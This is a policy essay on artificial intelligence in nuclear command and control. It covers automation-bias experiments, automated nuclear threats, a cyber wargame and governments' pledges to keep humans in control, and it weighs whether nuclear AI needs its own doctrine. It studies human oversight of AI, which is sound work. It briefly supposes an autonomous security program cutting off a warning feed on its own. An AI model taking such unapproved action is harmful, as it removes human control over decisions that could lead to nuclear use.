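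Cadets and the public seemed equally prone to algorithm aversion, rejecting correct AI advice in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds respectively. These figures probably overstate how often people distrusted good advice, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The percentages are based on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the 702 members of the public would have had (702 × 5 × 0.45, or about 1,580). If so, someone who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would count as having rejected its advice.

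The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only when advice arrived. Officers who relied on a program to notice attacks could make that kind of error if the program missed one.

Some remedies change how people work with a program. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make users think critically about a program's output and verify it independently. Explaining the output is less reliable, because an explanation that is too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

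The aircraft task included a safeguard of this kind, because participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice. A warning centre could do the same by having an officer assess the raw sensor data before seeing the program's result. An officer who sees the result first has no independent judgement to compare it with. The extra step would take time, perhaps a minute that a president could have used.

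Trainers could also make the program fail during drills, so that officers don't come to expect perfection. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids suggests this might help. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that militaries have strong incentives to train warning crews against automation bias, because they want their systems to work and to stay under their control. The drills would have to stay off the live screens to avoid a repeat of the false alarm of 1979.

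### Why a leader might want a machine to decide

Most governments would want to reduce the danger of an officer trusting a computer too much. But a government threatening an enemy might benefit if the enemy believed a computer was in charge.

Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to make believable. Suppose Russia invades a NATO country and threatens a nuclear strike if the alliance fights back. If NATO fights anyway, the Russian president has to choose between losing the dispute and starting a nuclear exchange that could destroy Russia. NATO may ignore the threat because he can still back down at that point, and NATO can predict that he would prefer to.

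In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could remove that choice. A computer programmed to launch when NATO attacks does not weigh the cost of retaliation unless it is also programmed to do so. They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

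An example with invented numbers shows how strong this logic is in theory. Suppose NATO gains 10 by defending its member if no nuclear strike follows, loses 1,000 if one does, and gains nothing by giving in. If the probability of a strike is p, the expected value of defending is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is positive only if p is below about 1 per cent. If a human leader would almost certainly back down, p may be below 1 per cent. But if NATO thinks there is even a 5 per cent chance that a working launch computer has been switched on, p is at least 5 per cent and NATO should give in.

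An automated threat works only if the opponent learns of it in time and believes that the leader can't quietly cancel it. If both sides automate their threats, neither can back down. An override would make an automated system safer, but an opponent who suspected that one existed would have less reason to give in. A leader therefore has a motive to leave out the override, or at least deny that it exists, even though it could stop a mistaken launch.

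Leaders who want to keep control of escalation may resist the temptation to automate their threats. A leader could announce an automated system and leave it off, but that threat would be hardly more believable than an ordinary one.

### Estonia, 2030

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether the threat would work on people by describing a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to 117 British members of Parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people. In the story, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon as soon as Russian early warning detected such an attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

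In the first public sample, people who read the automated version thought that, if NATO attacked, a Russian nuclear strike was 12.3 percentage points more likely than did people who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of the automated group strongly opposed attacking, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported an attack, so many people did not follow the cautious logic of the calculation above.

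The second public sample read a milder text that did not explicitly say a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to attack was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs first read a scenario in which Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read both versions of the milder text, in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives their average answers.

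| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, not automated | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to attacking, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO does not attack | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven of the 117. But they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility is true of the public but not of the MPs, whose views would matter more in a real crisis. Making the nuclear threat explicit affected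 MPs' willingness to attack about twice as much as automating it did.

Oddly, MPs became more willing to give in to a threat they found no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down from a computer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, automation would be useful to an aggressor even if nobody in the target government believed in it.

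The answers about accidents make the strategy look weaker. A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, so its strength should depend on the difference between the two. Automation raised the public's estimate of nuclear use after a NATO attack by about 12 points, and of a mistaken launch without any attack by about 13. It therefore made defiance and compliance seem more dangerous by about the same amount. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could itself push a country to back down. That would make sense if backing down led Russia to turn the system off, but the scenario included no such promise.

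The experiment probably also makes automated threats look more persuasive than they would be, because participants were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to work out whether a secret program existed, was on and had an override. Russia could try to prove this by demonstrating the system, but that might alarm the warning officers it needed to keep calm.

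### Players who feared losing control

Governments might also automate launch because they fear losing contact with their own weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using a wargame with 580 players, including military officers, officials, academics and people from industry. They formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

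The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. They described the weapon as very likely to succeed. Each team faced one of these conditions, both or neither.

The vulnerable teams did not shoot first, although much of the theory of nuclear stability would predict that they would, before they lost the ability to shoot. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were also vulnerable. None of the teams without a cyber weapon did. The numbers are small, since only about eight of the roughly 95 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons. But if having the cyber weapon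 made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that all eight would come from the half of the teams that had it.

Vulnerable players often said that the weakness had made them more cautious, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work. Players who had the cyber weapon seem to have been more confident. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an attack did more harm than fear of one. But they had told the players with the weapon that it would probably succeed, so some of this confidence came from trusting the briefing. A real commander would have more reason for doubt, but might be briefed just as confidently.

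Fear led many vulnerable teams to give launch authority to lower commanders in advance or to plan to automate launch, so that they could still retaliate. The count of nuclear strikes does not capture this effect. One team intended to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", referring to the Soviet system Perimeter. Another wrote that it would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level". Some teams also meant these steps to show the neighbour that its cyber weapon would not prevent retaliation, which is a defensive form of the commitment argument.

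In the milder first scenario, one team that had the cyber weapon and was also vulnerable ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. It planned to tell the neighbour about this order. A commander who lost contact with the capital would then have to decide, without being able to ask, whether the cause was a hack, a bomb or a broken component. A fault like the one in NORAD's computer in 1980 could lead to a launch that nobody in the cabinet wanted.

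Automation is also a strange response to a cyber weakness, since it gives software more authority. Automation would help if the launch program ran on separate hardware that the intruder could not reach. But the players knew only that an enemy had got into their command system and that the fix was unclear, so they had little reason to assume that another part of the system was safe.

The game had no opponent who reacted, and teams did not face the consequences of their plans. A cabinet that wrote "automate" on a form after an hour's discussion had not dealt with the generals, engineers and lawyers who would have to carry it out. The impulse to automate is still informative because it appeared among people with relevant experience who had not been prompted about AI.

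### From the experiment to the command post

People probably showed less automation bias in the aircraft task than they would in missile warning, because the task's AI adviser was wrong about half the time. A warning program that a military had accepted for service would be wrong far less often, and people seem to check more reliable programs less. But nobody in the experiments had spent years dismissing false alarms, as warning officers do.

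Higher stakes could make an officer check a warning more carefully, for fear of starting a war, or relay a doubtful one, for fear of missing an attack. Cadets who worked for a tiny amount of course credit felt neither fear. The experiments included time pressure, but a seven-second limit on a picture of a plane is different from several minutes of a developing crisis, when an officer can phone another command post and may also become more frightened.

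Expertise changes only some results. A comparison of 162 paired experiments, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that political elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. Researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear weapons, and the MPs may be another example, since automation made no difference to how credible they judged the threat to be. However, few MPs are nuclear specialists, and a prime minister would have advisers who are.

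Warning officers also work in groups. If three officers each had an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting a wrong assessment, as the cadets did, and judged independently, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 cases. If they looked at the same screen and the senior officer spoke first, the chance of all three accepting it could be close to 8.3 per cent. A second and third officer add much more protection when they see separate data and give their views before hearing the others'.

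Militaries can unintentionally lose human checks on warning systems, because one attraction of AI is that it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A similar staff reduction in early warning would remove many of the people who might notice a mistake. Training the remaining officers to be sceptical would help, but they would have fewer colleagues to ask and less time to check each alarm.

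## What nuclear-armed states say and do about AI

Officers can correct a warning program only if their government keeps them involved in warning. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the texts of these promises.

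Some governments have promised only that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Other governments' promises also cover the work that informs that decision, which is where militaries are most likely to use AI.

### What the promises cover

The Nuclear Posture Review is the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy. The 2022 working paper and the 2026 American and Russian reports were all submitted to conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five of the nine nuclear-armed states as nuclear powers.

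| Text | Main words | Warning and advice, or only the launch decision? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| British, French and US working paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Both, where an action is "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Both, where an action is "critical" |
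| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Only the decision |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Only the decision, unless "meaningful" adds more |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps not only on use |
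| US report, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Both |
| Russian report, 2026 | human judgement must "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

"Informing" is the word in the table that commits a state to the most. In Blair's timeline of an American launch, a promise about informing the president applies from the first minute, when a satellite detects a plume, and covers the warning teams' confidence rating and the briefing on options. A promise about the decision itself would apply only from about minute ten, when the president begins to weigh the options.

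The word "critical" makes the promise easier to keep, because each government can decide for itself which actions are critical. The confidence rating surely counts as critical, but the routine summaries that analysts write with language models, which worry Shanahan, probably don't.

The Trump administration's version leaves out "all actions critical to". This may strengthen the commitment, since it now covers everything that informs the president. But the 2022 version required a person in every critical action, while one person at the end of the process might satisfy the new one, so the commitment may instead be weaker. The administration may also have only meant to shorten the sentence.

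Even a promise about "the decision" could cover more than the final choice. Shanahan describes decision-making in American nuclear command as also including assessment, review and consultation. An American official could therefore read the Biden–Xi statement as covering the assessment of a warning, but there is no reason to assume that a Chinese official would.

The two governments also reported that statement differently. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House's account, in which the leaders affirmed human control over the decision. Beijing's version, which Lin quotes, specifies human control "instead of AI", which rules out AI control more explicitly but applies to the same decision.

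Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in South Korea, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which China declined to join. The Blueprint repeated the formula about informing and executing decisions. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) is misleading, because the Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons only called human control "especially crucial". China may have objected to the word "informing", but the Blueprint covered military AI in general, so China could have had other reasons to stay out.

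Britain has promised to keep political control of its nuclear weapons, which the prime minister could do even if software did much of the staff work. The promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so the government has at least not ruled out such use.

Pakistan has not quite committed itself to meaningful human control. It noted that some states had done so, said it supports the principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It endorsed the Blueprint more clearly.

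India has used both broader and narrower wording. The February statement covered "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include moving them or raising their alert level. In October 2026, Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari told a UN committee that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), he then said that humans should take "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

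In December 2024 Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Russia has a point, but its own phrase, "a decisive role", is no easier to define. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also found little clarity about what states mean by human control in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), but saw this as a reason to work towards a shared understanding.

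### One human at the end of the chain

Some of these promises require little. They would allow an arrangement Lin describes, in which software with no human involvement processes satellite and radar data, assesses the threat and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. Lin argues that this technically keeps a human in the loop and in political control. But the leader knows only what the system has reported about the attack, and automation bias makes its recommendation harder to refuse.

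In the American procedure, one program might classify the plume, and another might compare it with radar data and rate the threat as high. A third would rank the possible responses, and a language model would write the briefing. These systems would replace the officers who now rate the warning by minute four and the commander who briefs the president, but the president would still approve or reject a response.

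This chain satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, because a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It probably satisfies the British promise too. It may not satisfy the 2022 American wording. No human takes part in assessing the warning, which is surely critical to informing the president, so on a strict reading the chain breaks the promise. A defender of the chain could answer that the president is the human in the loop for the whole process. Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing warnings or recommending targets.

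Past usage supports the strict reading. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically meant that people verify and analyse what command systems report and handle technical problems, as well as making launch decisions. American officers did roughly this in 1979 and 1980, when they compared the attack shown on their screens with the raw sensor data.

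A veto is much less useful without separate information. Suppose the automated chain recommends a launch ten times because of false alarms and once because of a real attack. A president who cannot tell them apart and rejects half at random would stop about five of the ten mistaken launches, but would also have an even chance of dismissing the real attack. Officers with their own sensor feed might recognise nine of the ten false alarms and wrongly doubt only one real attack in a hundred.

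A real president would do better than a coin toss. He or she would know whether relations with the other country were tense, and might think, as Petrov did, that nobody would start a war with so few missiles. But this helps least in a severe crisis, when an attack is plausible.

Software could also have a large influence even with officers at every warning console. If planners prepared thirty options and a program picked the three that the president saw, the president would still decide, but the program would have ruled out the other twenty-seven. The 2022 American promise would require a person to take part in that selection if the government counted it as critical, but the Biden–Xi statement would not.

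### What American law and weapons rules add

Congress wrote a narrower principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about nuclear weapons. Execution means the steps after the president has decided, such as authenticating the order and sending the launch signal. Lin's automated chain would be compatible with this clause if people still performed those steps.

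AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* overstates Section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement by citing them as examples of laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions". The clause in Section 1638 is a statement of policy about carrying out the president's decisions, and Biden and Xi affirmed a principle without agreeing on any way to enforce it.

In 2012, the Pentagon adopted a definition of a human in the loop for autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. A person is "on the loop" if they can stop an automated attack but don't have to approve it. These definitions are clear enough for the launch of nuclear weapons, but they are less helpful for early warning, because a satellite that detects missiles does not attack anything.

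A human is on the loop when a warning program sends its assessment to the president unless an officer stops it within thirty seconds. If the officer has to approve the assessment before it goes out, the human is in the loop. The 2022 promise seems to require such approval for any critical assessment, but an officer who routinely approves everything within five seconds would provide little more protection than one who could only object.

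Nuclear surety rules, which are meant to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, are older and stricter. American standards require safeguards to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent unauthorised or inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure. A machine-learning program that could release unlock codes on its own would have great difficulty meeting these standards.

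The surety standards don't protect against a mistaken order from someone authorized to give it. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the order is genuine, the codes are correct and the crews are doing their duty. Software that helped produce the false warning could therefore contribute to a nuclear war without any breach of the standards. The rules on AI are much firmer for the weapon and its controls than for the assessment that leads to an order.

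### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but BusinessLIVE reports that they were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. After the Biden–Xi statement that November, it was unclear whether anything would follow. When Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the leaders did not discuss AI in depth, and no further talks had taken place by May 2026. CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control and move the subject to working-level experts.

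Trump and Xi agreed to more at their Washington summit in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

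The incident channel could help if AI agents broke into a foreign network without orders, since the government responsible for them could at least quickly say it had not ordered the intrusion. The channel does not limit where either country uses AI. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding. He said Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would also cover conventional war, including some of the ways such a war could become nuclear.

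The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the 2024 statement. Bessent described it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Being "involved" in a decision is also a lower standard than controlling it, and Lin's chain would meet that lower standard.

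The new dialogue could make these words more precise. Speaking of AI in general before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A three-way declaration with Russia, issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It gave no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports, and Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

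### Votes on a broader rule

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that demands "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The resolution is not binding, but it goes further than most national promises because it covers these systems as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which would put China,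 India and Pakistan among the abstentions.

These governments may accept human control over the decision but not want outsiders setting rules for the systems behind it. The vote alone doesn't establish this, because the UN General Assembly resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence might oppose the resolution because of that statement, whatever it thought about AI.

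A separate resolution on military AI in general passed with 167 votes in favour, five against and five abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were also among the five opponents of this resolution, while Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution led to three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

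The NPT conference could have turned the separate national promises into a common text, but it ended in May 2026 without consensus. In October a General Assembly committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons that referred to that failure. Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that 150 countries voted for it, China, Russia and North Korea voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

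ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that 75 states without nuclear weapons, meeting at a conference on the treaty that bans them, called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### What the United States is doing

Lin wrote in 2025 that the public did not know how any particular country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. NORAD's Pathfinder comes closest to being an exception. Lin thought the people who write reports in nuclear headquarters almost certainly used word processors that suggest how to finish a sentence, a use of AI that nobody objects to.

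American commanders have been enthusiastic in public. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, saw AI as a way to automate data collection, speed up processing and share data faster with allies, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. In March 2026 his successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped to analyse vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

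This is good evidence that STRATCOM uses AI for analysis, but it doesn't show which data the programs analyse or whether their results go to the officers who would brief a president. The commander was also describing a Pentagon campaign to create an "AI-first" workforce, and few commanders would play down their use of AI in that setting.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp were more modest in their assessment in a June interview with War on the Rocks (2026), judging that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said work on nuclear uses was continuing, and gave cybersecurity for NC3 as an example.

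A month later, Kimball's speech described a "rush" to develop autonomous weapons and put AI into nuclear command systems. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the Pentagon could be doing more with nuclear AI than it did two years ago and still be doing far more with AI elsewhere. But Kimball's evidence, at least for the United States, is mainly commanders' statements about data analysis and a government commission's 2021 prediction about combat in general. This evidence shows interest in AI and some use of it, but only weakly supports the claim of a rush to put it into nuclear command.

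Cybersecurity seems like one of the safer places to start using AI, since a program that looks for intruders doesn't assess attacks or propose targets. But the risk depends on what the program may do when it finds something. If it only alerts a technician, a mistake wastes some time, but if it can disconnect a computer by itself, it might cut off a warning feed during a crisis because unusually heavy traffic resembled an intrusion. Such a program would affect what the president is told, so the promise about "informing" should cover it.

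Modernisation will create more of these borderline cases. Lin points out that AI is another way of programming a computer, so nuclear forces could in principle use it wherever they use computers. Engineers replacing an old system may add a learned component for a good technical reason without anyone deciding that AI should have a role in nuclear command.

The clearest military use of AI is in conventional war. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. Most of the promises about AI and nuclear weapons don't apply to that work, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to respond with. In a war with China or Russia, similar software might help choose targets that include radars or command posts serving nuclear forces.

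Conventional and nuclear planning may also grow closer. In October 2024 STRATCOM's commander spoke of the potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". If staffs come to share planning tools, a program that the Pentagon tested and bought for conventional strikes could also help prepare nuclear options. This is an inference from one remark, but it is a plausible way for AI to come into use in nuclear planning without a separate decision to adopt it.

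### The other eight

Much less is public about the other nuclear-armed states, and the strongest evidence for several of them concerns intentions or older automation.

| State | Strongest public evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China | Its armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an opponent | Assessment by an outside analyst |
| Russia | Perimeter, which can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, was on duty in 2011 | Official statement, with no mention of AI |
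| Britain | Its AI strategy allows for AI in "strategic systems" | Official policy that names no specific use |
| France | It has promised human control of critical actions | Official policy that names no specific use |
| India | It sees "real questions" about AI in nuclear command | Official statement of concern |
| Pakistan | Fear of losing its weapons in a first strike might tempt it to automate | Inference from Horowitz's theory |
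| Israel | None | None |
| North Korea | A 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system | Law, with no mention of AI |

The assessment of China comes from a VOA interview with Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody has defined which decisions must stay with people. China's written promises don't define them, and neither do those of most other nuclear-armed states. China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first should reduce the pressure to act on a warning, provided its leaders keep to it in a crisis.

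Russia can probably reconcile Perimeter with its 2026 report. If officers in the bunker decide whether to launch, human judgement has a decisive role. But like the leader in Lin's example, they might have only the system's instruments to go on. Perimeter creates this dependence with Cold War technology, so a promise that deals only with AI would not necessarily cover it.

North Korea's law is the clearest official text in favour of automatic retaliation. "Automatic" could mean that a computer launches the missiles, or that commanders have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim Jong Un. Standing orders are much easier to arrange and need no AI. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell which he had chosen, and he may prefer to keep them uncertain.

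Israel has a particular reason to stay silent about keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons, since it neither confirms nor denies that it has any.

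## Whether AI in nuclear systems needs its own doctrine

Most official promises about human control are only a sentence long. A doctrine for AI would have to cover much more, including which jobs machine-learning software may do in a nuclear force, what evidence is required before it is used, who approves changes and who is accountable for mistakes. Nuclear forces already have rules about safety, testing and authority, so the dispute is over whether AI is different enough to need its own doctrine.

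### Where learned software is different

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wants governments to rethink their fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic inspections of how a state might use nuclear weapons by accident, through a misunderstanding or without proper authority. Isabelle Williams made the case in September 2026 in the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She writes that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. All three assumptions may be wrong for AI.

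The assumption about design is weakest for learned programs. Lin accepts that people generally can't read the rules these programs follow, and adds that the programs can identify correlations but not causes. He still regards machine learning as another way of programming ordinary computers, in which bad data still produce bad results.

Older software, written by people, could also fail in baffling ways, and nobody managed to reproduce NORAD's failure of November 1979. But engineers can usually read such software and rule out a whole class of errors. Researchers are trying to do something similar for learned programs by translating their internal numbers into concepts people can follow. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Until they do, trust in a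 learned program has to rest on its behavior in tests and the safeguards around it.

Testing is a separate problem because the available tests can't show that a warning program is reliable enough for its warning alone to justify a launch. Horowitz reasonably answers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that "militaries want their systems to work". They test new equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already one of the main reasons the American military has been slow to adopt it. If so, the existing rules are working as intended.

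But a commander who wants a reliable warning program may be unable to tell whether he has one, since no real attack has ever tested it. Commanders also don't control their own budgets or deadlines. The Air Force refused NORAD a separate test computer before the 1979 false alarm, and Horowitz himself expects friction between cautious officers and governments in a hurry to adopt AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting at which more than sixty specialists discussed testing. Several described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. The summary concludes that the usual ways of buying and evaluating software probably won't be enough.

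AI suppliers also update their models often. If a fail-safe review took place every five years and a supplier updated its model every three months, about twenty versions would enter service between reviews, and the reviewers would have examined only one. A military can refuse the updates and keep a tested version, but that version may become less effective as adversaries build new missiles, and any security flaw discovered later will stay in it. Officers face the same choice with older software, but less often.

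Governments have long bought missiles and computers from companies, but they specified what they wanted and were usually the only customer. AI companies build mainly for civilians and may attach conditions. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's safeguards in February 2026, shortly after the Federation's meeting. Williams adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models. A contract can give the military a fixed copy of a model and the right to test it, but it can't give either group the knowledge it lacks.

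AI can also influence a nuclear decision through several systems at once. CSIS's *Left of Launch* describes how machine learning might help design ballistic missiles, run logistics and find an enemy's mobile launchers while a human still decides whether to fire. Williams considers the debate about a human in the loop too narrow for this reason. But the same point weakens the case for a doctrine specific to nuclear AI, because rules that covered only NC3 would miss the conventional targeting programs and office chatbots that could affect a president's choices. A government would first need to list where AI is used and where its output goes.

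These differences are good reasons for extra rules on testing, updates and purchasing, but weaker reasons for a single doctrine. A program that predicts bearing wear and one that recommends a nuclear strike have little in common except how engineers built them.

### Judging each job separately

Lin offers five principles instead. People should remain the most important part of nuclear command. A state should judge AI together with the rest of its nuclear posture (its forces, alert levels, command arrangements and plans), because a false alarm is more dangerous to a state that plans to launch on warning than to one that can wait. It shouldn't rely on international agreements to limit AI, but it can limit the risks from its own AI systems. And it should use AI to strengthen human control where possible.

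Lin's example of the last principle is the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program, which continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons remain fit to do so. Debt, drinking or a security violation can disqualify them. AI could search the records and pass anything worrying to a human reviewer. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks the programme should also cover staff who work with AI, because there are public reports of people's behaviour changing after they interacted with such systems.

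CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) identifies four areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk: keeping the weapons safe and secure, helping forces survive an attack, giving leaders more time and calming a crisis. In five others, AI could raise or lower the risk, depending on how and why a state used it.

To judge a particular use, Lin asks whether six conditions hold:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
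- Companies already do something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against the facts, or "ground truth".
- Users can switch the AI off and carry on without it.
- There is an independent way to limit the worst failures.

The more of these conditions a use meets, the safer it probably is. In his lecture slides *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) provisionally scored broad categories of nuclear command. Force management, the day-to-day control of the weapons, met all six conditions, situation monitoring met about four, and decision-making met only one. The next table applies the same conditions to three narrower jobs.

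| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Early-warning fusion | Advice on courses of action in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes, usually one part | No | No |
| Commercial analogue | Yes, for aircraft and factory machines | Partly, since few companies face an enemy who fakes the data | Weak |
| Time for review | Yes, days or more | A few minutes | Minutes in a missile attack, days in a regional war |
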